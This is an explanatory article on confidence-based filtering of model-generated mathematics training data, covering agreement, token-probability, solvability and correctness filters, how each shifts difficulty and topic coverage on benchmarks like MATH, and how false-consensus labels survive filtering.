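# Confidence-based filtering of self-generated training data and its effect on difficulty and topic coverage

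## How models generate and filter their own training data

Confidence-based filtering cleans the training data that language models write for themselves or for each other. Developers improve a model at a task such as mathematics by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on worked examples. People can write those examples, but experts are scarce, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, notes that the marginal cost of large human-labelled datasets grows rapidly. So developers often have a model write the examples. Many of its answers are wrong, so a filter has to remove them before training. A confidence-based filter keeps the problems on which the model's repeated attempts largely agree and drops the rest. It needs no answer key, but the problems it drops tend to be the harder and less common ones.

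The current practice of training models on their own filtered outputs goes back to two papers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Later that year, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the known answers with the answer the model reached most often across several attempts at each question.

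### One problem, step by step

In an example problem from Huang and colleagues, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four main courses at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend?

First, the model produces K attempts, each a complete solution. The attempts differ because the model picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. Huang and colleagues drew 32 attempts per question, and Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, drew ten. The paper shows three attempts at the restaurant bill. Two add the dishes up to $90, add a 20% tip and get $108. The third leaves out the appetiser, adds a $16 tip to $80 and gets $96.

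Next, a program extracts the final answers and merges those that mean the same thing. Extraction is easy if every attempt ends in a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", but merging takes more care. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues set out rules that ignore spaces, allow units to be present or absent, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as one number, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. For *OlympiadBench* (2024), He, Luo and colleagues used an algebra program that subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result is zero. Merging errors distort every later step. If one attempt at the restaurant problem had ended in "108" and another in "$108.00", a program comparing raw text would have counted three different answers instead of two. Such errors are more likely when answers are formulas than when they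 are whole numbers.

Then comes the count. Write $a_k$ for the merged final answer of attempt $k$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The most common answer $\hat{a}$ and the agreement are

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a], \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = \hat{a}].$$

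Here the most common answer is 108, and the agreement is 2/3, or about 67%. With ten attempts, the agreement is always a multiple of 10%, so a threshold of 75% has the same effect as one of 80%.

Finally, the filter keeps a problem only if the agreement reaches the threshold. A threshold of 60% keeps the restaurant problem, while one of 70% removes it. If the problem is kept, the two attempts that ended at 108 enter the training set, and 108 becomes a pseudo-label, which is a generated answer treated as correct during training. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those two.

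For questions taken from existing datasets, Huang and colleagues set no threshold and kept every attempt that matched the most common answer. A question with 30 matching attempts out of 32 contributed 30 solutions, and one with eight contributed eight, so uncertain questions were represented less but not removed. Shi and colleagues use an agreement filter in the strict sense because they apply a hard cut-off. Problems that miss it contribute nothing to the first stage of training, though the second stage returns to them.

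No one checks that 108 is right. The method relies on the correlation between agreement and correctness. Huang and colleagues found that on the training questions of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the most common answer was correct more often when more attempts gave it. But if most attempts had left out the appetiser, 96 would have passed with the same score, and the model would have trained on a mistake. High agreement on a wrong answer is a false consensus, which cannot be detected from the agreement score alone.

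The correlation can also weaken as training goes on. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, says that this style of training often greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A threshold that worked well for the original model may therefore work less well after retraining.

### Four kinds of filter

Papers use "confidence" and "filtering" loosely, giving similar names to four quite different procedures. Only one requires a known answer for each problem.

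| Filter | What it scores | Known answers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of attempts that give the most common answer | No |
| Token probability or entropy | How probable the model's own wording was, or how spread out its next-word predictions were | No |
| Solvability verdict | A model's judgement on whether the problem can be solved as stated | No |
| Correctness | Whether an attempt's final answer matches the reference answer | Yes |

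The token-based filters work from numbers that the model computes anyway as it writes. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, separate two of them. Sequence surprisal looks at the tokens the model actually wrote. For an attempt $o$ of $|o|$ tokens it is

$$U(o) = -\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log p(o_t \mid o_{<t}),$$

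the average of the negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Entropy looks at all the tokens the model could have written at a given point, and it is low when nearly all the probability sits on a few of them:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid o_{<t}) \log p(v \mid o_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary.

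Either number can be computed from a single attempt, so these filters need much less compute than agreement. Unlike agreement, they also depend on how an attempt is worded. Two attempts that both end at 108 can have different surprisals because one is phrased more oddly, and a fluent wrong solution can score very well. Yang and colleagues warn that neither number is a probability of being correct unless it is calibrated, and that different measures of a model's uncertainty may rank attempts differently. They discuss these scores mainly as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever scores well, but a score can also serve as a filter when compared with a threshold.

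A solvability verdict is a model's judgment of whether a problem is complete and consistent, made without considering attempts to solve it. Developers prompt a model for this verdict and drop the problems it rejects. This is useful when the problems are machine-written, since they may lack a needed quantity or contradict themselves. In principle, a very hard problem passes as long as it is well posed. In practice, that depends on whether the judging model can tell a broken problem from one it cannot solve, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do this well near the limit of its ability. No one has to supply an answer for each problem, though the method still depends indirectly on human labels if developers trained the judging model on human ratings.

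Filtering by correctness is the strict approach. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, which samples several attempts at each problem, deletes those whose final answer differs from the reference answer, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The sampling step is called rejection sampling, and fine-tuning on the result is called rejection tuning. STaR also filters by correctness.

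The correctness filter and the agreement filter can treat the same problem in opposite ways. If two of ten attempts are correct and the other eight give eight different wrong answers, a correctness filter keeps the two correct attempts, while an agreement filter with a 50% threshold discards the problem. If seven of the ten instead agree on the same wrong answer, the agreement filter keeps all seven and the correctness filter discards them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that some solutions reach the correct final answer by flawed steps. Both filters can keep these solutions because neither checks the reasoning.

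### Where the problems and the labels come from

In most of this work, people supply the problems and the model writes only the answers. Tong and colleagues note that researchers typically leave the problems unchanged, or alter them in a controlled way, so that a reference answer is still available. A fixed set of problems also lets researchers count what enters a filter and what remains afterward, by difficulty or topic.

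Models can also write the problems. Huang and colleagues strung together several existing questions in random order and had the model continue the text with new ones. These new questions had no reference answers, so the researchers kept only those on which the model's attempts agreed strongly. Yang and colleagues note that generated tasks may be invalid, too easy or too hard. Losses in coverage are also harder to detect when the model writes the problems. If it seldom writes difficult geometry problems, the filter has few to remove, and comparing counts before and after filtering won't reveal the gap.

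The model that writes the answers, or labels, need not be the one that trains on them. Huang and colleagues used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, for both. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model answers the problems and a stronger one trains on those answers. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023 to study the future problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves, with the weak model standing in for the people. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 8 billion parameters, writes the labels for Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion.

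In a weak-to-strong pipeline, an agreement filter keeps problems on which the weak model's answers agree with one another. It can discard a problem because those answers differ too much, even if the strong model could have learned a lot from it.

Burns and colleagues also introduced the usual metric, performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares three accuracies on the same test: the weak model's, the strong model's after training on the weak model's answers, and the strong model's after training on true answers, which they call the strong ceiling.

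$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Say the weak model solves 20% of the test problems and the ceiling is 30%. If the strong model solves 25% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 5 of the 10 available points, and the PGR is 50%.

The name "ceiling" is a little misleading because it is the result of one training run, and another run can beat it. In the same example, a strong model that solved 32% would have a PGR of 120%. Shi and colleagues report values above 100%. One plausible reason is that the true answers come with human-written solutions, which Tong and colleagues describe as less detailed and less useful for training than generated ones. PGR also exaggerates small changes when the gap is narrow. If the weak model is only five points below the ceiling, one extra point of accuracy raises PGR by 20 percentage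 points, so PGR is best read alongside the plain accuracies.

### The benchmarks

The accuracies nearly always come from a handful of mathematics collections, some of which also supply the training problems.

GSM8K is the easiest of these datasets. Cobbe and colleagues had human writers produce about 8,500 grade-school word problems, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. The problems have no difficulty ratings, which limits what we can learn about a filter from them.

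MATH is much more useful for that purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues took 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, and labelled each with a subject and a difficulty level. The seven subjects are prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. The levels run from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), and level 5 is the largest group in the training set. These levels describe difficulty for people, which may not match difficulty for a model. They are also set within each subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may well be easier than a level 5 problem in precalculus.

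MATH500 is a set of 500 problems drawn uniformly at random from the MATH test set, and its mix of levels and subjects resembles that of the full test set. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) created it for *Let's Verify Step by Step* when they moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training set to enlarge it. MATH500 no longer separates the strongest models. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved 6.9% of MATH, whereas Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists GPT-5 at 99.4% on MATH500. A difference between two filters will therefore show up on MATH500 only if the models in the experiment are small or fairly old, like the Llama 3 and DeepSeek models in Shi and colleagues' study.

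For harder material, researchers use competitions above that level. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is open to students who did very well in an earlier round. According to the Mathematical Association of America, it has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes merging answers trivial. The 2025 benchmark version has only 30 problems, so each one counts for more than three percentage points, and a small gain can be luck.

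OlympiadBench, collected by He and colleagues, is far larger, with 8,476 problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese, each labelled by topic. About a third come from competitions, and the rest are at the level of the Chinese college entrance examination. More than half include an image, so models that read only text can't use them. Another 1,748 ask for a proof, and He and colleagues left those out of their automatic scoring because no accurate method existed. A score on OlympiadBench therefore usually covers only a subset of the problems, and two papers' scores are comparable only if both used the same subset.

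## Why an agreement threshold removes hard problems

An agreement filter removes hard problems because a model's attempts at them tend to end in different answers, even though the filter doesn't measure difficulty itself. A cut-off turns moderate differences in agreement into very large differences in how often problems are kept.

### The chance that a problem survives

Imagine that a model attempts one problem thousands of times. Call the answer it gives most often the leading answer, and write $q$ for the share of attempts that give it. The filter sees only $K$ attempts, and luck affects how many of them give the leading answer, just as it affects how many of ten coin tosses come up heads. Suppose the other attempts scatter over many different answers, so that none of those can reach the threshold. The problem then survives if at least $\tau K$ attempts give the leading answer, where $\tau$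 is the threshold. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

$$S(q) = \sum_{m=\lceil \tau K \rceil}^{K} \binom{K}{m}\, q^m (1-q)^{K-m}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $m$ attempts match, and the sum starts at $\tau K$, rounded up to a whole number.

With ten attempts and a threshold of 70%, at least seven attempts have to match. A problem with $q = 0.9$ passes the filter about 99% of the time, one with $q = 0.5$ about 17% of the time, and one with $q = 0.3$ about 1% of the time. Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.3 therefore reduces the chance of passing by a factor of more than 90.

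Suppose a pool has 1,000 problems: 500 easy ones with $q = 0.9$, 300 medium ones with $q = 0.5$ and 200 hard ones with $q = 0.3$. On average, the filter keeps about 494 easy problems, 52 medium ones and 2 hard ones. The share of hard problems falls from 20% in the pool to 0.4% in the training set.

The same pool fares differently under other settings:

| Attempts | Threshold | Easy kept | Medium kept | Hard kept | Hard share afterwards |
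|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | nearly 100% | 62% | 15% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 70% | 99% | 17% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 70% | 99.8% | 6% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 70% | nearly 100% | 0.8% | almost none | under 0.001% |

A looser threshold keeps more hard problems, but even at 50% agreement, their share falls to about a fifth of what it was before filtering. A 90% threshold also removes a quarter of the easy problems.

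Extra attempts remove more of the hard problems, even though they give a better estimate of agreement. A hard problem with $q = 0.3$ can pass a 70% threshold only when the estimate is badly off, which happens occasionally with ten attempts and almost never with 40. As the number of attempts $K$ grows, the survival curve turns into a step, and only problems with $q$ above the threshold stay. Problems just above the threshold become more likely to survive. At $q = 0.8$, the survival rate rises from 88% with ten attempts to 96% with 40.

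Agreement varies more in real pools than in this example. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model attempted 83 problems from the AMC, the competition round below the AIME, 32 times each. Its answers ranged from nearly unanimous on some problems to badly fragmented on others. A difficulty group therefore has a spread of $q$ values, and its retention rate is the average of $S(q)$ over that spread. If 20 of the 200 hard problems in the example had $q = 0.9$ and the other 180 stayed at 0.3, about 22 would survive instead of 2, and about 20 of the 22 would come from the high-agreement group.

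The assumption that other answers scatter can also fail. If the model gives each of two answers half the time, either one can reach seven out of ten, so the problem's chance of passing the filter rises from 17% to 34%. If it passes, the two answers are equally likely to become the pseudo-label.

### Why attempts at hard problems disagree

The calculation so far assumes that hard problems have low $q$. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method called STONE, offers a simple explanation of why they do. It treats a problem as a chain of $k$ steps, each of which the model gets right with a probability above one half but no higher than $p$. It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that different intermediate results always lead to different final answers. Two attempts then agree only if they match at every step, which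 has probability at most $p^k$.

Two attempts match at a step if both are right or both make the same mistake. If each attempt has probability exactly $p$ of getting the step right, they match with probability at most $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never more than $p$ when $p$ is above one half. For $p = 0.95$, this expression equals 0.905, so $p$ is a loose bound. Over $k$ independent steps, the probability that they match at every step is therefore at most $p^k$.

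With $p = 0.95$, two attempts at a 20-step problem agree at most 36% of the time, and two attempts at a 50-step problem at most 8% of the time. Ten attempts contain 45 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches is at most $45p^k$, which is 27% for a 100-step problem. The filter is much stricter, since it requires seven matching attempts rather than two.

The same model also gives $q$ directly. Since every step is more likely to go right than wrong, the leading answer is the one that gets every step right, and if each step succeeds with probability exactly $p$, then $q = p^k$. At $p = 0.95$, $q$ is about 0.77 for five steps, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for 20. With ten attempts per problem, a 70% threshold would keep 83% of the five-step problems, 38% of the ten-step problems and 3% of the 20-step problems. The model in this example is just as accurate on each step of the long problems,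 but it has more steps on which to make a mistake.

A short problem can also be hard if it requires an unusual idea. It then has a low $p$ rather than a large $k$. With two steps at $p = 0.55$, $q$ is only about 0.30.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Chen and colleagues note that this assumption excludes systematic and correlated errors, and they call it a deliberate simplification. If every attempt misreads the same condition, the attempts will agree far more often than $p^k$ implies. Agreement will also be higher if the model corrects its own slips, or if only a few final answers are possible, as in a multiple-choice test, so that quite different mistakes lead to the same answer. The formula is best read as describing how random slips accumulate, and it is a poor guide to the agreement on any particular problem.

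*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) provides some direct evidence that confidence falls as rated difficulty rises. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, was less confident on unseen problems at higher difficulty levels. The paper measured confidence as a probability computed by the model rather than as agreement between attempts, but the two should usually move together.

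### How often the vote fails in practice

Chen and colleagues also measured agreement on 29,434 mathematics problems. They had Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, attempt each problem eight times with its long private reasoning switched off, then compared the most common answer to each problem with the reference answer.

On 9% of the problems, no answer appeared in at least half of the attempts. On the other 91%, the most common answer was right 87% of the time. Results were much worse on the 9,218 problems where at most six of the eight attempts agreed. No answer appeared in at least half of the attempts on 28% of these, and the most common answer was right on 69% of the rest.

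An 80% threshold requires seven of eight attempts to match, so on these figures it would remove all 9,218 uncertain problems, or 31% of the pool. About half of these, some 4,600, would be discarded even though their pseudo-label, the most common answer, was correct and came from at least half of the attempts. The rounded figures imply that about 93% of the labels would be correct among the roughly 20,200 problems kept.

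The wrong-label rate is much lower among the kept problems than among the uncertain ones, so the threshold does clean the data. But it also discards thousands of correct labels from the part of the pool where the model has most left to learn. Perhaps 1,400 or 1,500 wrong labels remain in the training set, and at least seven attempts agreed on each of them.

### Hard problems that pass with the wrong answer

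Those errors remain because the filter selects on uncertainty, which can differ from difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives an example from competition mathematics in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to evaluate $z + 6/z$ for a complex number $z$. The problem had a difficulty score of 0.75 out of 1, and the model answered the original wording correctly. On seven rewordings with the same meaning, it gave the correct option twice, the same wrong option three times and no usable answer twice. An agreement filter applied to those seven responses would drop a problem that the model can solve.

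A threshold does more damage when it keeps a problem whose most common answer is wrong. In one problem from Chen and colleagues, the correct answer was 296, but six of eight attempts contained the same mistake and reached the same wrong answer. Agreement was 75%, so a 70% threshold would have kept the problem and trained the model on the wrong answer.

A wrong answer can reach high agreement only if the errors are concentrated on it. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves this formally. When the leading answer is wrong, the agreement score is the share of attempts that give that answer, so errors scattered over many answers cannot produce high agreement. The paper measures the scatter with a number $L$, defined so that no single wrong answer takes more than $1/L$ of the wrong attempts. A wrong answer's share of all attempts therefore cannot exceed $1/L$, and a leading answer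 with a higher share must be right. If $L$ is 2, any agreement above 50% guarantees a correct answer, but if $L$ is 1, one wrong answer can account for all the errors and no threshold is safe.

On problems where the leading answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. The safe threshold for a typical case is therefore between 67% and 75%, and about half of the cases would need a higher one. This counts against the idea that wrong answers mostly scatter. These thresholds assume that the filter has each answer's true share, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it.

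More attempts don't solve this either. Wang and colleagues split the error in a majority vote into two parts. One is sampling variation, where the most common answer in a small sample differs from the leading answer. The other is a leading answer that is itself wrong. For a problem with two possible answers, the probability of the first kind of error is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-2K\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right),$$

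where $\rho$ is the probability that an attempt is correct. This shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. The second part doesn't shrink at all. If attempts are correct 30% of the time, the bound guarantees that a vote among 16 attempts is wrong at least 72% of the time, and a vote among 64 attempts at least 99% of the time. Extra sampling makes the wrong label more certain. Wang and colleagues add that, in general, no one can identify these cases without some outside source of correct answers.

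The most common answer is wrong much more often on harder tests. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, took a majority vote over 16 attempts by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The vote was wrong on 35% of MATH500, 51% of the AMC problems and 81% of AIME 2024. A stronger model would do better on all three, but its majority answer would presumably still be wrong more often on the problems that are hardest for it.

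On the hardest problems, voting can do worse than picking one attempt at random. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) looked at GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. On the hardest fifth of the questions, single attempts by OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini were right about 5% of the time, and voting lowered accuracy to roughly zero because wrong answers outvoted the occasional correct one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found something similar for two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting reduced accuracy on 57% of the problems for a Qwen model and on 66% for a Llama model, though average accuracy rose slightly for both because accuracy improved greatly on a few problems.

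These error rates cover all votes, but an agreement filter keeps only answers with high agreement, so the relevant error rate is the one for those answers. Ding (2026) measured it in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course, who drew 50 attempts per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. On GPQA, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 48% of the time for gpt-4.1. For gpt-4.1-mini, they were wrong 39% of the time without a request to reason step by step and 28% with one. The 28% rate is the most relevant to training data, because developers normally collect attempts that include reasoning. It is still about four times the 7% implied by Chen and colleagues' measurements on a much easier mix of problems.

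Agreement depends heavily on the form of the answer. On GPQA, where each question has four options, gpt-4.1 had an average agreement of 89%, and its most common answer was right on 48% of questions. On AIME problems, which have a thousand possible answers, its average agreement was 46%, and its most common answer was right 17% of the time. Ding reports that confident errors on AIME often scattered across different wrong numbers. An agreement filter would therefore discard most of the AIME problems and keep most of the GPQA questions, with about half of the GPQA labels wrong. Part of the high agreement on GPQA had little to do with the science, since gpt-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of the questions when Ding shuffled the options.

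Even requiring unanimous agreement can leave many wrong answers in the data. In *Tempo-Zero*, Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) generated videos by computer program so that they knew the exact answer to every question about them. Models made eight attempts at each of 7,420 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was wrong on 52.5% of the questions. On 14.8%, all eight attempts chose the same wrong option, which would pass any agreement threshold. On another 26.3%, at least one attempt was right but lost the vote. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also describes correct answers being outvoted on hard reasoning tasks. The share of unanimous errors is probably lower for open mathematics problems, where accidental agreement is less likely than on multiple-choice video questions.

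Using a larger model or adding a second one may not catch the errors that an agreement threshold lets through. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across attempts stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models grow. In a small comparison by Ding, gpt-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of the same GPQA questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Chance would have produced about five such matches. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent.

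Filtering can leave a dataset with few wrong labels overall but many among its hard problems. In the earlier pool, 20 of the 200 hard problems had $q = 0.9$. If all 20 are cases of false consensus, about 567 problems survive in total, and only about 3.5% of their labels are wrong if the other labels are right. Someone who checked a random sample of the training set would conclude that the labels were good, even though about 20 of the 22 surviving hard problems have wrong ones. This example is extreme, since some hard problems with high agreement will have correct answers. But wrong labels should still be concentrated among hard problems more generally, because the threshold removes most hard problems with scattered attempts and keeps those where the attempts agree, whether or not the shared answer is right. These errors arise in a single pass of filtering, before training on the wrong labels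 can make them more common.

### Flawed problems among the hard ones

Some of the problems that the filter removes are flawed and should be removed. A problem with a missing condition or an ambiguous question can lead to many different answers because the model makes different assumptions on different attempts. Low agreement then reflects the flaw in the problem much more than the model's ability.

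*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) shows how common flawed problems can be among apparently hard ones. The researchers began with about 37,500 of the hardest problems in BigMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters attempted each one 64 times, and the researchers kept the 8,922 problems on which every attempt missed the reference answer. Many of these were impossible as stated because they were incomplete, referred to a missing figure, or had a wrong reference answer.

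The researchers tried two ways of removing these, both with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the first, the model judged whether each problem was solvable, accepting 5,922 and rejecting 3,000, about a third. In the second, the model attempted each problem three times, and the researchers kept a problem only if the majority answer matched the reference. That left 958 problems, or 11%.

The true share of flawed problems is probably between a third and 89%. A third may be too low because the verdict can't detect a wrong reference answer when the problem itself reads well. The 89% figure is too high because the stricter test also removes sound problems that GPT-5.4 failed to solve. Even if only a third are flawed, the problems that a model never solves are a poor sample of difficult mathematics.

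Removing the suspect problems helped one of the two models the researchers trained. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 24.2% on MATH500 after training on all 8,922 problems, 28.0% after training on the 5,922 and 32.2% after training on the 958. The Qwen model's score barely changed, going from 82.2% to 81.6%. Cleaner data may not be the only reason for Llama's gain, since GPT-5.4 could solve the 958 problems, which are therefore likely to be easier.

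These proportions don't carry over directly to an agreement filter. Chen, Prasad and colleagues selected problems by comparing attempts with reference answers, so their selection includes every problem that the model solves correctly but whose reference answer is wrong. An agreement filter keeps such a problem if the attempts agree on the true answer, and gives it a better label than the original dataset had. It tends to remove incomplete and ambiguous problems, but only when the attempts produce different answers. If the model fills in missing information the same way every time, the filter keeps the flawed problem.

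The filter also cannot distinguish flawed problems from sound but difficult ones, because both can produce ten attempts with six different answers. A stricter threshold removes more of both. How much of this removal is beneficial depends on where the problems came from. In a carefully edited collection such as MATH, most of the hard problems removed are probably sound. In a large collection scraped from many sources or written by a model, many of them may be flawed.

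## How much difficult material filtering removes

Researchers have measured how much difficult material all four kinds of filter remove, mostly using the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset. An agreement filter lowered the average difficulty level much more than a solvability verdict or a filter based on token probabilities did. Correctness filters also remove a lot of difficult material, but researchers have measured that loss differently.

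### Agreement filters

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had a weak model attempt about 6,000 MATH problems ten times each. As they raised the agreement threshold step by step, the average difficulty level of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66. The share of problems at levels 4 and 5 shrank, and problems at levels 1 and 2 came to dominate the set. The mix of topics also shifted.

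These data are self-generated only in a broad sense, because the set-up is weak-to-strong: weak models label the data used to train a stronger one. The two weak models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Deepseek 7B Chat, solved only 24% and 11% of MATH500, so the filter removes problems on which a fairly poor labeller has low confidence. A better labeller would answer more of the level 4 and level 5 problems consistently, so the same thresholds would probably remove fewer of them.

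A drop of 0.82 may sound modest on a five-point scale, but it takes very unequal retention rates to produce one. Suppose that each level's retention rate is a fixed fraction $r$ of the rate one level below. If the pool starts with $n_\ell$ problems at level $\ell$, the average level after filtering is

$$\bar{\ell}(r) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\, n_\ell\, r^{\ell-1}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{5} n_\ell\, r^{\ell-1}}.$$

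MATH500 has 43, 90, 105, 128 and 134 problems at levels 1 to 5. Their average level is 3.44, close to the starting average in Shi and colleagues' data. If each level's survival rate is $r$ times that of the level below, lowering the average to 2.66 requires an $r$ of about 0.64. A level 5 problem is then about a sixth as likely to survive as a level 1 problem, and level 5 falls from 27% of the set to 11%. A real filter may not follow this pattern exactly, but any filter that lowers the average to 2.66 on this mix of problems must remove at least 38% of them, and more if it doesn't remove the hardest first.

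Shi and colleagues also found that the share of correct labels rose consistently with the threshold, as intended. Some of that rise must come from the loss of hard problems, because a model's labels are usually worse on those. If label accuracy fell by 15 percentage points with each difficulty level, lowering the average level by 0.82 would raise overall accuracy by about 12 points, even if the filter couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within a level. Overall accuracy could therefore rise without any improvement in the labels of the hard problems that remain. Reporting label accuracy separately for each level would show whether those labels improved.

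Agreement filters can also discard many problems when the labelling model is good at mathematics. In *FLAMES*, a study of how to build synthetic mathematics data, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) started with 150,000 problems that a Qwen model wrote by complicating existing GSM8K and MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which solves 84% of MATH, attempted each problem three times. Requiring all three answers to match kept 45,000 problems (30%), and requiring at least two to match kept 90,000 (60%).

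Nobody had rated these synthetic problems for difficulty, so the counts don't distinguish hard problems from broken ones. Both are probably common, because a model was used to make the problems more complicated.

### Correctness filters

Tong and colleagues made the best-known measurement for a correctness filter, though it is now mostly of historical interest. They examined the part of the MetaMathQA dataset that consists of new solutions to the MATH training problems, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and filtered against the reference answers. After filtering, 51.1% of the level 5 problems had no new solution. Level 5 was the largest group among the original problems but accounted for only 10.5% of all solutions in the filtered data.

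Two different losses lie behind these figures. Some problems vanish, because every attempt at them failed. Others survive with only a few solutions, so they carry little weight in training. If each attempt at a problem is correct with probability $p$, and the model makes $M$ attempts, then

$$P(\text{problem vanishes}) = (1-p)^M, \qquad \text{average number of solutions kept} = Mp.$$

With ten attempts per problem, a hard problem with $p = 0.05$ drops out of the data about 60% of the time and contributes half a solution on average. An easy problem with $p = 0.8$ almost never drops out and contributes eight solutions on average. The easy problem is therefore 2.5 times as likely to appear in the data, but it contributes 16 times as many solutions. The second ratio matters more for training because the model learns from each solution it sees.

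A rough calculation for MetaMathQA separates the effect of losing level 5 problems from the effect of having fewer solutions to those that remain. Suppose level 5 made up 27% of the original problems, as it does in MATH500. Losing half of them would cut that share to about 15%, even if every problem at the other levels survived. The further fall to 10.5% means that each surviving level 5 problem had, on average, about two-thirds as many solutions as a surviving problem at another level, or fewer if some easier problems were also lost.

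Making more attempts per problem makes hard problems less likely to vanish from the training data, but they remain underrepresented. At $p = 0.05$, raising the number of attempts from ten to 100 cuts the chance that a problem vanishes from 60% to under 1%. When Tong and colleagues drew more than 100 attempts per problem from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, it produced at least one correct answer for 90% of the problems in MATH500. But the easy problem still gets 16 times as many solutions as the hard one at any number of attempts. Under an agreement filter, by contrast, extra attempts remove more of the hard problems.

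The bias was milder on GSM8K, where most problems are easy enough for several attempts to succeed. By the same logic, today's models would lose far fewer level 5 problems than GPT-3.5 did, but the loss would shift to harder material.

*Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes the construction of a large training set. The developers first reversed the usual filter. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem four times without extended reasoning, and they discarded every problem it solved even once, on the grounds that training on such problems would add little. That left 815,300 problems. A stronger reasoning model then attempted each one five times, and the developers kept the 459,600 it could solve. This correctness check removed 44% of a pool already selected for difficulty.

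That 44% is an upper limit on the loss of useful hard problems. *Closing the Data Loop* describes the rejected items as too difficult or ambiguous, but its counts don't separate the two. A problem with a wrong reference answer would also fail the check, and the Cog-DRIFT experiments suggest that such defects are common among problems that a small model never solves.

### Solvability verdicts

A solvability verdict is supposed to remove only broken problems. Seegmiller and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct judge the solvability of MATH500 problems, which aren't broken.

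| Level | Problems | Judged solvable | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 37 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 105 | 81 | 77.1% |
| 4 | 128 | 88 | 68.8% |
| 5 | 134 | 68 | 50.7% |
| All | 500 | 349 | 69.8% |

The model rejected 151 of the 500 problems, and nearly all of those rejections must be mistakes. At level 5 it was right only slightly more than half the time. The groups are small, but the 35-point gap between levels 1 and 5 is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

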